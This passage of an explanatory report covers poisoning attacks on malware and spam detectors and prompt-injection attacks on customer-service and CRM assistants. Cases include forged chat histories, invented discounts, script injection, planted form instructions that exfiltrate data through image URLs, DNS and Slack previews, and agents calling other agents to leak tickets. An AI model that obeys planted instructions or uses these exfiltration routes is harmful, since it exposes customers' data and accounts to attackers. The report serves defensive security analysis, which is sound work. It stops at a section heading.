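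Another AVID (2023) entry describes how McAfee researchers found unusual samples of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) on VirusTotal. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants. Some would not run, but security products still assigned them to the original ransomware family. *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of an early entry in a catalogue by the US research organisation MITRE, concludes that the variants poisoned the data used to train models. It is not clear that this made any model less accurate.

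MITRE's current catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), rates attack techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and it rates both training-data poisoning and model extraction as realized. The ratings cover all kinds of AI, including language models, so they do not establish that criminals have successfully poisoned or copied a commercial detector.

### What researchers have made work

Attacks have had much larger effects in the laboratory. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail, and made it useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

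Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes Kaspersky's later attempt to poison one of its own models. The model quarantines suspicious emails based on their technical headers, and it learns from verdicts that the rest of the anti-spam system produces automatically. An attacker could therefore send obvious spam with headers that imitate a rival company's. The system would correctly label the messages as spam, and the model would learn to associate the rival's headers with spam.

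This worked once false examples made up about 5% of the training data. With 100 million training emails, the attacker would have to send 5 million, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. The researchers then added a trigger, a date in one of the headers, so that the model would quarantine the rival's mail on the day of its release. With the trigger, 0.1%, or 100,000 emails, was enough to shift the model's verdicts. That figure may overstate how well the trigger itself worked, because at 0.1% the model still relied on other parts of the headers. It relied mainly on the date only when the share reached 1%.

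The usual quality checks found nothing wrong in either experiment. The researchers had put the same proportion of false examples into the test data, as a real attack would tend to do, so the model scored well by repeating the mistake. When they set the date a year ahead, even a special comparison of the old and new models' scores did not reveal the attack.

More recent studies target labels from VirusTotal. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, made harmless Android apps look malicious by adding a small piece of known malware that the apps never ran. They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and every one was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. No engine flagged any of the more than 20,000 apps they repackaged without the malware, so repackaging did not cause the detections.

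Lan and colleagues simulated the next step on detectors they had trained themselves, using about 32,000 apps, to avoid contaminating public data. Mislabelling 328 apps, or 1%, cut a neural network's detection rate by about ten percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A similar drop in a model built from decision trees took ten times as many mislabelled apps. Turning one chosen app into a false alarm took far fewer, in some cases only five mislabelled near-copies of it, or about 0.015% of the training data. As with the law firm, the false labels were concentrated where the model had little other evidence.

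In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered small parts of Windows programs that antivirus engines look for, so that the engines labelled malware as harmless and harmless programs as malicious. The features that machine-learning detectors use changed much less. Eight detectors trained on the altered files misclassified an average of 92% of the original programs, although the altered files for each program made up only 0.06% of the training data. The detectors' performance on other files hardly changed.

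Those labels came from 13 antivirus engines that the researchers ran themselves. In a smaller test on VirusTotal, altered harmless programs received enough detections to be labelled malicious under the usual cut-offs. Altered malware lost many of its detections, but Yang and colleagues claim only a potential risk of evasion. The evidence that outsiders can cause false alarms through VirusTotal is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can hide malware this way.

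Hidden triggers also work well in the laboratory. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports average success rates above 99% against a neural-network malware classifier in some settings. None of these recent experiments poisoned a vendor's live detector. A vendor that checks uploaded files or ignores other companies' verdicts might never train on the false examples. Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal uploads. In their scenario, the victim is anyone who builds a new detector from VirusTotal labels.

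### How much data an attacker can reach

Researchers often assume that the attacker controls a large share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues looked at 16 papers on poisoning that reduces a model's accuracy. The attacker altered 10–30% of the data in 13 of them and more than 30% in the other three. In 20 of the 32 papers on hidden triggers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the data, and in the rest less than 10%.

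Only 6.6% of the practitioners said outsiders could access their training data, while 71.6% said outsiders could not. To use a hidden trigger, an attacker must also be able to send inputs to the finished model, and 4.7% reported that outsiders had both kinds of access. But 48.1% adapted models that someone else had trained, so an attacker could plant a trigger in one of those models without touching the company's own data.

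These percentages probably understate the exposure of detectors. Only 13.7% of the participants worked for cybersecurity companies, and the survey asked about channels that practitioners knew of. A detector's training data has to include malicious files and emails, which attackers write. An attacker without access to a vendor's database can still upload a file or send an email and wait for the vendor to collect it.

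## Misleading a customer-service assistant in conversation

A visitor to a shop's website can attack its customer-service assistant by typing into the chat window. This is called direct prompt injection, in which the user's own text makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. The visitor may want free use of the language model, a copy of the system prompt, or a discount that the company never offered. In more serious attacks, the assistant produces output that harms someone else or uses a tool, such as a password reset, on behalf of the wrong person.

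### Free use of a company's model

An assistant that recommends comics may run on a general-purpose model that can also write software. The operator pays for the computing and relies on the system prompt to keep the model on topic. Chema Alonso, a security researcher and vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare, showed at a conference in Prague how this restriction can fail. According to Lupa.cz's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, the assistant on a comics website refused when he asked it directly for programming help, but wrote a program when he made the request part of a question about choosing a comic. He also outlined how to connect the assistant to other software so that more people could use it at the operator's expense. Alonso said the trick works fairly often, but he gave no success rate.

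Fast Company reports that in late 2025 Reddit users claimed to have got past a keyword filter in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and gained free use of the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude. Researchers also got harmful answers from Rufus. In one test, it refused to help find a basic item of clothing but then listed places to get dangerous chemicals.

Many stories of this kind rely on screenshots as evidence. In March 2026 a viral post claimed that Pepper, the assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write software. A Chipotle spokesperson said someone had made the image in Photoshop and that Pepper did not use generative AI. Soon afterwards, posts claimed McDonald's assistant would debug Python programs, and one suggested using it instead of paying for Claude. A person familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this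 and that McDonald's believed the images were fraudulent.

Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot, without any image-editing software. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out earlier messages that explain the answer. The posts about McDonald's all used the same image as proof, so their number added little evidence. Chipotle's denial is fairly strong, since an assistant without a generative model could not have written the program. The McDonald's denial came from an unnamed source, so that story is unsupported but not disproved. A test that other people can repeat, or the model provider's record of the conversation, would be much better evidence than a screenshot.

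### A conversation history that visitors can rewrite

Kaya and colleagues ran such tests on 17 chatbot plugins, seven made for the publishing system WordPress and ten for any site. They installed the plugins on their own test website and inspected the traffic between the browser and each plugin. Eight of the plugins, which about 8,000 websites used in August 2024, kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and never checked whether anyone had altered it.

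Each message in that history is labelled by role: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the visitor's messages, "assistant" for the model's replies and "tool" for the results of tools. The instruction hierarchy relies on these labels, but the eight plugins let the visitor choose them. A visitor could insert a fake reply in which the assistant had already agreed to a request. In seven of the eight, they could also insert new instructions that seemed to come from the operator. The model could not distinguish these forgeries from genuine messages because the software passed them on with the same labels.

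The researchers tried this on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1% of the assistants revealed it. A forged system message raised the rate to 56%, and a forged assistant message raised it to 55%. At least one of the methods worked on 219 sites (73%). This comparison exaggerates the effect of forgery, because the forged messages also contained instructions to reveal the prompt, whereas the ordinary request was only a question. The researchers also had no original prompts to compare with the answers, so they judged by hand whether each answer looked like a real system prompt.

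The leaks themselves did little damage. About three-quarters of the extracted prompts were minor variations on standard templates and contained nothing sensitive. A copy mainly helps an attacker by showing which rules to get around. Most operators had tried to prevent unrelated use, since 97% of the prompts instructed the assistant to refuse questions outside its subject. Four plugins exposed the operator's prompt in plain text, so visitors could have read it without tricking the model. A fifth exposed the key that the website used to pay for its model, and anyone who copied the key could have used the model directly.

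None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in its own logs, although some operators could find them in the model provider's records. An operator who checked only the plugin's logs after a story like the one about McDonald's might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

Kaya and colleagues recommend storing the conversation history on a server, or attaching a digital signature to each genuine message so the software can detect changes. They told the eight vendors about the flaw in October 2024. By December the largest had moved the history to its server. The second largest said some customers' workflows depended on altering messages, so it left the flaw in place and began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. The other six had not fixed it when the researchers wrote their paper. The researchers counted about 5,700 websites using the seven unfixed plugins in April 2025.

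The train operator Eurostar made a similar mistake, although Kaya and colleagues thought larger commercial platforms were generally less prone to them. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found the flaw, which the firm reported to Eurostar in June 2025 and made public in December. As Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) explains, the browser sent the whole conversation with each request. A safety check examined only the latest message, according to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*. An attacker could therefore send a harmless message and, once it had passed the check, replace it with text that would reach the model unchecked.

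Pen Test Partners showed that a visitor could use this to bypass the check and read the assistant's internal instructions. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* mentions the theft of customer data as a possible further step, but adds that Eurostar had not connected the assistant to its customer database. The company told City AM the same.

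### How far a stricter system prompt helps

An operator who cannot repair the plugin can still change the system prompt. To measure how much this helps, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated assistant for a water-bottle shop and tested it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They based its system prompts on the ones they had extracted. The loose prompt, a type they found on 36% of sites, told the model to act as a sales agent and respond positively. The hardened prompt, similar to those on 33% of sites, told it to do nothing unrelated to its role. A third version added a ban on programming.

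The researchers attacked each model ten times under each set of conditions. The attack was an ordinary message from the visitor in one set of trials, and a forged assistant reply followed by a short request in another. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 11 models.

| Attacker's aim | How the attack arrived | Loose prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt with programming ban |
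|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Ordinary message | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Reveal the system prompt | Forged reply | 41 | 38 | 42 |
| Write a program | Ordinary message | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a program | Forged reply | 59 | 38 | 15 |
| Misuse a tool | Ordinary message | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| Misuse a tool | Forged reply | 48 | 67 | 71 |

A stricter prompt stopped every ordinary attempt to get a program, and banning programming by name also made forged replies much less effective. The five OpenAI models also accepted forged system messages, which produced a program in 98% of attempts under the loose prompt, 62% under the stricter one and 24% when the prompt banned programming.

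Kaya and colleagues say that forgery makes attacks three to eight times as successful, citing programming as an example. The gain varies widely with the attack's aim and the prompt. With the loose prompt, forged replies were about six times as successful as ordinary messages at getting a program, but only about 1.3 times as successful at misusing a tool. With the hardened prompts, no ordinary request for a program succeeded, so the ratio can't be calculated.

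The stricter prompts did not protect the tool. In this test, the assistant could notify staff on the messaging service Slack when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it send a link to a different channel that the whole organisation could read. A prompt that forbids unrelated work may not help here because sending notifications is part of the assistant's job. Attacks using forged replies succeeded more often under the stricter prompts, and the researchers do not explain why. GPT-4o resisted all ten forged system messages under the loose prompt but obeyed all ten under the stricter one. A company therefore has to test its own combination of model, prompt and tools.

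The averages also hide large differences between providers. With the loose prompt, an ordinary message led to misuse of the tool in every attempt on Google's three models, a third of those on Anthropic's three and 2% of those on OpenAI's five. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to newer ones. The rates may also understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, because the researchers chose from only five wordings for each aim and did not try to develop stronger attacks.

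The researchers found many live websites whose assistants had tools, but they did not attack those tools. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, 144 of its assistants had at least one switched on, and 42 used tools that the operators had built themselves. Data that the plugin leaked suggested that some of these custom tools could look up orders or recover passwords.

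### Strangers' text in the assistant's knowledge

A visitor can also leave text on the website for the assistant to read in someone else's conversation. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could collect a site's pages automatically, but they did not separate the operator's words from customers' reviews and comments. Seven then gave all this text to the model under the system label, so a visitor's review had the same standing as the operator's instructions.

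Kaya and colleagues examined 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin to see how often real shops were exposed. Thirty-six displayed customers' reviews or comments, and the assistants at 13 of these gave details from them when asked about particular complaints. Given the sample size, the true share of exposed shops among those using the plugin could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%. The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the 13% figure measures exposure rather than successful attacks. It may be too low, since some assistants refused to discuss individual customers and the researchers asked each assistant at most five questions.

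The researchers tested the attack on their simulated shop by planting a comment meant to make the assistant search the web for a competing brand of water bottle and show the customer the results. Under the loose prompt, this worked in about 40% of attempts when the software added the page text to the system prompt, and in about 13% when it used the tool label. The more capable models were often the easiest to mislead when the text was in the system prompt, perhaps because they follow instructions there more closely.

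The researchers built two prototype defences. One, UGCBuster, uses a language model to find user-generated content, such as reviews and comments, on a web page so that the plugin can leave it out. In a small test on 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right content with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. However, if a shop excludes its reviews, its assistant can't answer questions about them.

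The other prototype uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for each tool. It adds a rule against obeying requests to change how the tool works, and specific limits, such as using only the channel and topics that the operator has chosen. This cut the attacks' success rate by 40–75% when the researchers repeated their experiments, though an attacker who adapted the wording to the new rules might do better. If this particular tool should always send notifications to one channel, a more reliable solution is to set the channel in ordinary software instead of letting the model choose it.

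### Promises and discounts

Making an assistant promise something is easier than making the company keep the promise. In late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its ChatGPT-based assistant to agree with everything he said. According to Fast Company, the assistant then agreed to sell him a $76,000 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar, but the agreement alone did not get him the car.

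Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%* retells a British shop owner's account of a more troublesome case. A customer spent an hour talking to the shop's assistant, first about its skill with percentages and then about discounts on an imaginary order. The assistant invented a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. The customer placed an order worth £8,000, expected to pay a fifth of that, and threatened to sue when the owner asked him to cancel. The owner cancelled the order himself. Nobody appears to have confirmed this account independently. If it is true, the shop lost time and faced a legal threat, but it did not have to give the £6,400 discount, because the code did not exist in its system and a person still controlled the order.

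Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who helped found the bug-bounty company Intigriti, has also obtained promises of discounts through AI systems, according to the RetailDetail interview *Pirate Inti De Ceukelaire*. He asks who is responsible when an assistant grants a discount in writing. The Air Canada decision offers limited guidance, because the customer in that case had asked an honest question. A court might well be less sympathetic to someone who had spent an hour trying to talk the assistant into a discount.

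The danger increases when the assistant can issue the money. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe a support system that handles requests by email and displays quoted text as earlier messages in the conversation. An attacker can write a request and include a fake quoted reply in which the company's staff appear to approve it. In their example, the assistant accepts this as approval for a $4,200 refund. This is the email version of the forged history in the chatbot plugins. They name no company that paid such a refund, so the example shows how the method works but not that anyone has lost money to it.

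### When a browser runs the reply

A web page can contain code as well as text. If chat software puts the model's reply straight into the page, a visitor may be able to make the model write code that the browser then runs. This is a form of cross-site scripting, which web developers have long known about, but it is unusual because the company's own assistant writes the malicious code.

Researchers at the news site Cybernews found a flaw in Lena, the customer-service assistant of the computer maker Lenovo, on 22 July 2025. They sent a single message of about 400 characters that began with an ordinary product question and then specified the form of the answer. The reply made the browser send its session cookies to a server the researchers controlled, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*. A website uses a session cookie to recognise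 someone who has already logged in, so anyone with a copy may be able to use the account without a password.

The researchers captured the cookies of Lenovo's support staff, as *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) also reports. A criminal could have used these to log in as an employee and perhaps read customers' conversations. ITPro adds that an attacker might have been able to run commands on Lenovo's systems and move through its network, but it reports no test of either step. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August. According to CX Today's *Yellow.ai's Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*, Cybernews found the same kind of flaw in the assistant of Yellow.ai, which sells chatbots to other businesses.

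Eurostar's assistant also returned code that the browser treated as part of the page. Donald used only harmless examples but warned that an attacker could insert malicious code or phishing links, according to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. In his tests the code appeared in his own chat window, so another customer would have been at risk only if the conversation had reached that person's browser. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* calls this plausible if Eurostar ever replayed or shared chats. The system also checked conversation identifiers poorly, which might have helped an attacker, but the researchers did not try to open anyone else's conversation.

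The developer mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, thinks Pen Test Partners overstated its findings. In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, the developer argues that a vulnerability generally requires an attacker to cross a security boundary, such as a login or another user's session, with a demonstrated effect. By this standard, most of the Eurostar report describes normal behaviour for a language model, possible improvements and one minor web flaw. The standard is useful for comparing the two cases, because the Lenovo researchers obtained other people's cookies, while the Eurostar researchers showed no effect on anyone else. Eurostar still had good reason to fix the weaknesses, which would have mattered far more once its assistant could open bookings.

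Unlike prompt injection itself, this flaw has a reliable fix. The chat software can convert the special characters in every reply so that the browser displays any code as text instead of running it.

### Messages and actions in the company's name

Many assistants offer to email customers a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire realised that a visitor can influence both the text of that email and where it is sent. If the visitor gets the assistant to write a false security warning, the transcript function may send it from the company's real support address. Because of that address, email filters that consider the sender are less likely to block the warning, and the recipient is more likely to believe it.

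Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that security teams often treat the simple form of this attack as a curiosity. In one case, however, the assistant also accepted messages by email and trusted the sender's address, which De Ceukelaire could fake. He impersonated a person and had the assistant send them a phishing email from the company's support address. Some assistants would also use their tools on the impersonated person's account, and in some instances he could get a copy of the answer.

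De Ceukelaire presented the research in August 2026 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. He reported earning more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. The payments suggest that companies accepted at least some of his findings, but they cover several kinds of attack. Neither he nor Ayoub says how many of the assistants he tried were vulnerable, or that criminals have used the transcript method.

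Conversation alone can also be enough to get confidential information from an assistant that has access to it. A large professional services firm hired Ali Dehghantanha, a cybersecurity professor, to test its AI assistant, and he extracted client data in less than an hour, according to the University of Guelph's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Away Your Company's Data* (2025). The assistant may have served the firm's staff rather than its customers.

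Attackers caused harm through Meta's support assistant in May 2026. Over a weekend, pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for tricking the assistant into resetting passwords were circulating on Telegram. As part of its normal reset process, the assistant would add a new email address to an account, and whoever controlled that address could then take over the account.

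Accounts of the timing differ. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the wave of takeovers began on Friday 29 May, and Meta disabled the assistant's ability to change email addresses and passwords that evening. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began to spread on Telegram on 31 May. Meta said it had resolved the problem and was securing the affected accounts, but it did not disclose how many were affected, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*.

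Malwarebytes thinks Meta had let the assistant change email addresses and reset passwords without enough checks on the user's identity. If so, the assistant may have followed its instructions exactly, and the attack may not have been prompt injection in the strict sense. A model that better resisted manipulation might have done the same. Some victims told the news site 404 Media that they could not reach a human through the usual support channels. The Decoder adds that disputes went to a manual review that reportedly took days, by which time the thieves had resold the accounts.

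## Planted instructions and stolen customer data

Instructions planted in a shop's reviews can mislead its assistant, and an attacker can also plant them in a support ticket or an enquiry form. Indirect prompt injection through a ticket or form takes effect when an employee asks the assistant to process the text. The assistant often works with the employee's access, which usually covers far more customer data than the attacker can see.

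### From a web form to a stolen customer list

Suppose a furniture company's website has a form for requesting a quote. An outsider enters a name and an email address, then fills the details box with a few ordinary sentences followed by instructions meant for an AI assistant. The website saves the form in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where sales and support staff keep records of customers and enquiries. The instructions have no effect yet, because the database only stores the text.

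Two days later, a salesperson asks the assistant to summarise the new enquiries. The assistant calls a tool to fetch them, so the model receives the salesperson's request and the outsider's instructions in the same stream of text. If the model follows both, it calls the tool again to fetch other customers' email addresses. The CRM system allows this because the salesperson has permission to see those records.

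The customers' addresses are now in a chat window on the salesperson's screen, but the outsider still doesn't have them. A common way to get them is through an image. A web page usually contains only an image's web address, which the browser uses to request the image from a server. The planted instructions tell the assistant to end its summary with an image from the outsider's server and to write the customers' details into the image's web address. The salesperson's browser requests the image automatically, and the outsider's server logs the request with the details in it, even if the image doesn't exist.

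This theft requires an assistant that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the assistant never read forms from outsiders, the instructions would not reach the model. If it could read only the new enquiry, it could leak only what the outsider had written. If the chat window loaded no outside images and the assistant had no other way to send data, the customers' details would stay on the screen.

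Willison thinks the route by which data leaves the system is generally the easiest of the three to remove. An assistant that handles enquiries has to read them and often needs customer records to answer them, but it seldom needs to display images from unknown websites. He also argues that reducing an attack's chance of success is not enough, because an attacker can keep submitting forms.

Planted text can do other damage even when not all three conditions are met. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, against Einstein, the CRM company Salesforce's assistant. He planted records that would take effect when a sales representative asked a routine question about recent cases, aiming to reroute customer contacts through an attacker's domains. An attacker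 who can change contact details does not need to extract the customer list, because customers' messages will go to the attacker.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with their CRM records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a public form on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead, the record of a possible customer. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security told Salesforce that an outsider could combine the two to steal data. The flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

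Noma's researchers put their instructions in the form's description field. The field accepts about 42,000 characters (ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, 2025), which leaves ample room for both a believable enquiry and the instructions. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent answered some harmless questions in the planted text, looked up other leads' email addresses and added an image whose URL contained them.

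Salesforce already had a defence against data leaving by this route. Its pages carried a Content Security Policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. But Willison's *ForcedLeak* explains that one of the approved domains had expired. The researchers registered it when anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. The browser followed the policy correctly, and the lead data appeared in the researchers' server logs. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* adds that the attack had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data went to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

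Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its list. In September 2025 it also announced that Agentforce would enforce Trusted URLs, a check that stops agents from sending output to web addresses outside an approved list. Neither change made the model better at recognising planted instructions. A Salesforce spokesperson told SecurityWeek that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

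Blocking the route for sending data out was sensible because it protects the data even when the model is fooled. It also made the data's safety depend heavily on the check working correctly.

### SalesBleed

A year later, Zenity bypassed the check. On 24 September 2026 it published a set of Agentforce flaws it called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack again began with a Web-to-Lead form and needed no Salesforce login. The agent had a tool for querying records, which in a typical installation could reach customer accounts and contacts. Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes in its instructions, but it could have asked for anything else the tool could reach.

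Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the Trusted URLs check misread some domain endings and character sequences. The check therefore let through addresses it should have removed, and Agentforce could again return an image with stolen data in its address. Poireault says the theft used DNS, the system that turns a domain name into the numerical address of a server. If the stolen data is part of the domain name, the DNS lookup can deliver it to the attacker before the browser requests the image.

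Antipov reports that Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policies had blocked the content, even though the data had already been sent out. The employee would have had good reason to think the defence had worked. Investigators therefore have to check what the browser requested, and not rely on the message.

Zenity found that customer data could also leak through Slack. When someone posts a link there, Slack automatically fetches the page to show a preview. If an agent posted a link to the attacker's site with customer data in the address, Slack would send the data to the attacker even if nobody clicked the link. A policy that controls which images the employee's browser loads doesn't prevent this, because Slack makes the request.

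The third flaw, which involved no theft, was that Agentforce could reply to a discussion in Slack without asking anyone to confirm. The reply also did not clearly show who had triggered it. A planted lead could therefore make a company's own agent post phishing messages to its staff.

Both reports describe attacks of this kind as "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to click on a malicious link. In Antipov's account, however, an employee still has to ask Agentforce to process the lead, and the attacker can't choose when. But the lead would stay in the database even if the agent's conversation were deleted, and each new request about it is another chance for the instructions to work.

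Salesforce learned of the flaws on 1 June. According to Poireault, it fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, and Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed the fix on 19 August. The bypass therefore remained usable for about 11 weeks after Salesforce learned of it. Zenity had confirmed fixes for the whole attack by 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now require an employee's confirmation by default.

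Another firm, Capsule Security, had already found a way to steal data from Agentforce through public forms, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (April 2026), an entry in its collection of AI incidents. Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Salesforce and Microsoft both released patches. These discoveries suggest that a company should not treat a patched leak as proof that the assistant has no other way to send data out. They don't establish that Agentforce is less safe than its competitors, since researchers may have studied it more closely.

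### Why new exits keep appearing

Software often fetches web addresses automatically, and each feature that does so may let an attacker send stolen data out. Zenity traces the image method back to June 2023, when researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs used a planted email to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, in an attack it called EchoLeak. Microsoft then restricted the images that a browser could load from Copilot's answers.

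Simonovich and colleagues at the security firm Cato Networks found three more ways to steal data from Copilot, which he disclosed in *ReLeak* in December 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* explains how these methods avoided the new restriction, which applied only to the browser. One used Microsoft's messaging program Teams to make the request. In another, Copilot saved a document containing the address, and a Microsoft service that inspects stored files visited that address. The third used Copilot's feature for running code. Microsoft has patched all three.

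Cato also found that Copilot rejected a planted instruction written as a direct order but followed a version that looked like a routine business requirement. This fits OpenAI's view that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering. Training may have taught the model to distrust obvious commands, but genuine customer messages often contain requirements. A customer might ask a company to send all invoices to a new accounts department, and a useful assistant has to help with that or pass the request to someone who can.

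### When one agent calls in another

Attackers can also steal data without sending it to an outside website. ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support requests, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents for this work. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the firm AppOmni, showed how a person with few permissions could use a support ticket to read someone else's ticket.

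AppOmni describes a test with two of the product's built-in agents, both restricted to administrators. One read tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he submitted a ticket with instructions to copy the description from another person's ticket into his own, and to find other agents if necessary.

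When the administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, it could not carry out the instructions itself, so ServiceNow's software searched for an agent that could and found the one that managed records. That agent read the private ticket and copied its contents into Costello's ticket, where he could read them because users can always see their own tickets. The agents had the administrator's permissions, so the company's access rules had worked at every step.

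This attack had the same three elements as SalesBleed, but the data left through a database field, so a check on web addresses would not have stopped it. In other tests, Costello got agents to email the contents of records and to give a user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

The attack depended on several settings that were on by default. The language model supported the feature that lets agents find each other, and ServiceNow automatically put agents from the same chat channel into one team and made each new agent visible to the rest. The agents also had to be able to act without a person's approval. An administrator could have set this up without realising that the agent for sorting tickets could reach the one for changing records.

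ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, according to The Hacker News (2025). AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, from early 2026, adds that the company emailed customers about the matter and that the feature was still on by default. Costello thought customers should have to turn it on themselves.

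A user obtained a record that the access rules had denied them, which is a security failure by almost any standard, including the strict one that the developer mldangelo applied to the Eurostar findings. ServiceNow has a point when it calls the behaviour intended, since the feature exists to let agents ask each other for help, and customers can restrict them. But that does not make the result acceptable. If a default setting permits this, many customers will probably leave it on.

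Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix would be to have a person approve the agents' actions, which would remove some of the benefit of automation. His own report gives another partial remedy, separating agents into teams so that one that reads tickets cannot call on one that changes records. Approval works only if the person understands what they are approving, and an administrator who sees dozens of requests a day may start to accept them all, just as analysts get used to false alarms.

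AppOmni had a commercial reason to stress the danger because it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for attacks of this kind. AppOmni (2025) announced the product on 19 November 2025. ServiceNow's confirmation makes it unlikely that the demonstration was wrong, but AppOmni does not say how many companies have the vulnerable combination of agents and settings. The attacker also needed an account that could submit tickets. Whether an outsider could get one depends on whether the company opens its support system to customers or only to staff.

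### Flaws that a better model would not fix

The attacks on Agentforce and Now Assist would have failed at the start if the language models never obeyed planted instructions. Attackers could still have exploited two other flaws in customer-service systems.

AppOmni found the first of these, in ServiceNow, and named it BodySnatcher. A company can connect ServiceNow to outside messaging applications so that people can talk to its AI agents there. destinationCRM's *AI in CRM*, an article by a marketing director at AppOmni, explains that some connections identified the person writing by an email address and a shared digital key that never changed. An attacker with both could pose as a supervisor without a password or a second login code, and then tell the agents to create accounts, change settings or export customer files.

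AdExchanger's account mentions only the email address. The difference matters because email addresses are easy to find, while a secret key should be hard to get. But if many customers share one permanent key, a single leak exposes them all, and an attacker then needs only the email address.

The model could not detect the deception in this case because the software identified the requester as a supervisor, and supervisors may export customer files. A model trained to be more suspicious might have refused some of the attacker's requests, but it would also have refused real supervisors, since it received the same information about both. Ordinary software can solve this problem by checking the person's identity before the model receives the message. AdExchanger reports that ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher quickly but did not change the agents' ability to find each other.

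The second flaw was in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. The security firm Varonis discovered it in November 2025, and Google released a patch in June 2026. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, an attacker who took over one chatbot could secretly watch conversations and message customers as the bot. In some cases the attacker could also interfere with other chatbots in the same Google Cloud project, a shared space where a company keeps related services.

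Such an attacker could have asked a bank's customers for their passwords in the middle of a genuine conversation. The customers would have been on the right website, talking to what looked like the right assistant. Training the model to refuse to write such messages would not have protected customers, because the attacker could write the messages without it. The remedy was to separate the chatbots so that control of one gave no control over the others.

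An attacker would first have had to compromise a chatbot to exploit the Dialogflow CX flaw, which is much harder than filling in a public form. Varonis found no evidence that anyone used the flaw before the patch, and Google said it knew of no affected customers. But a company that tested its assistant only by typing difficult messages into the chat window would have found neither this flaw nor BodySnatcher.

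### Whether criminals use planted instructions

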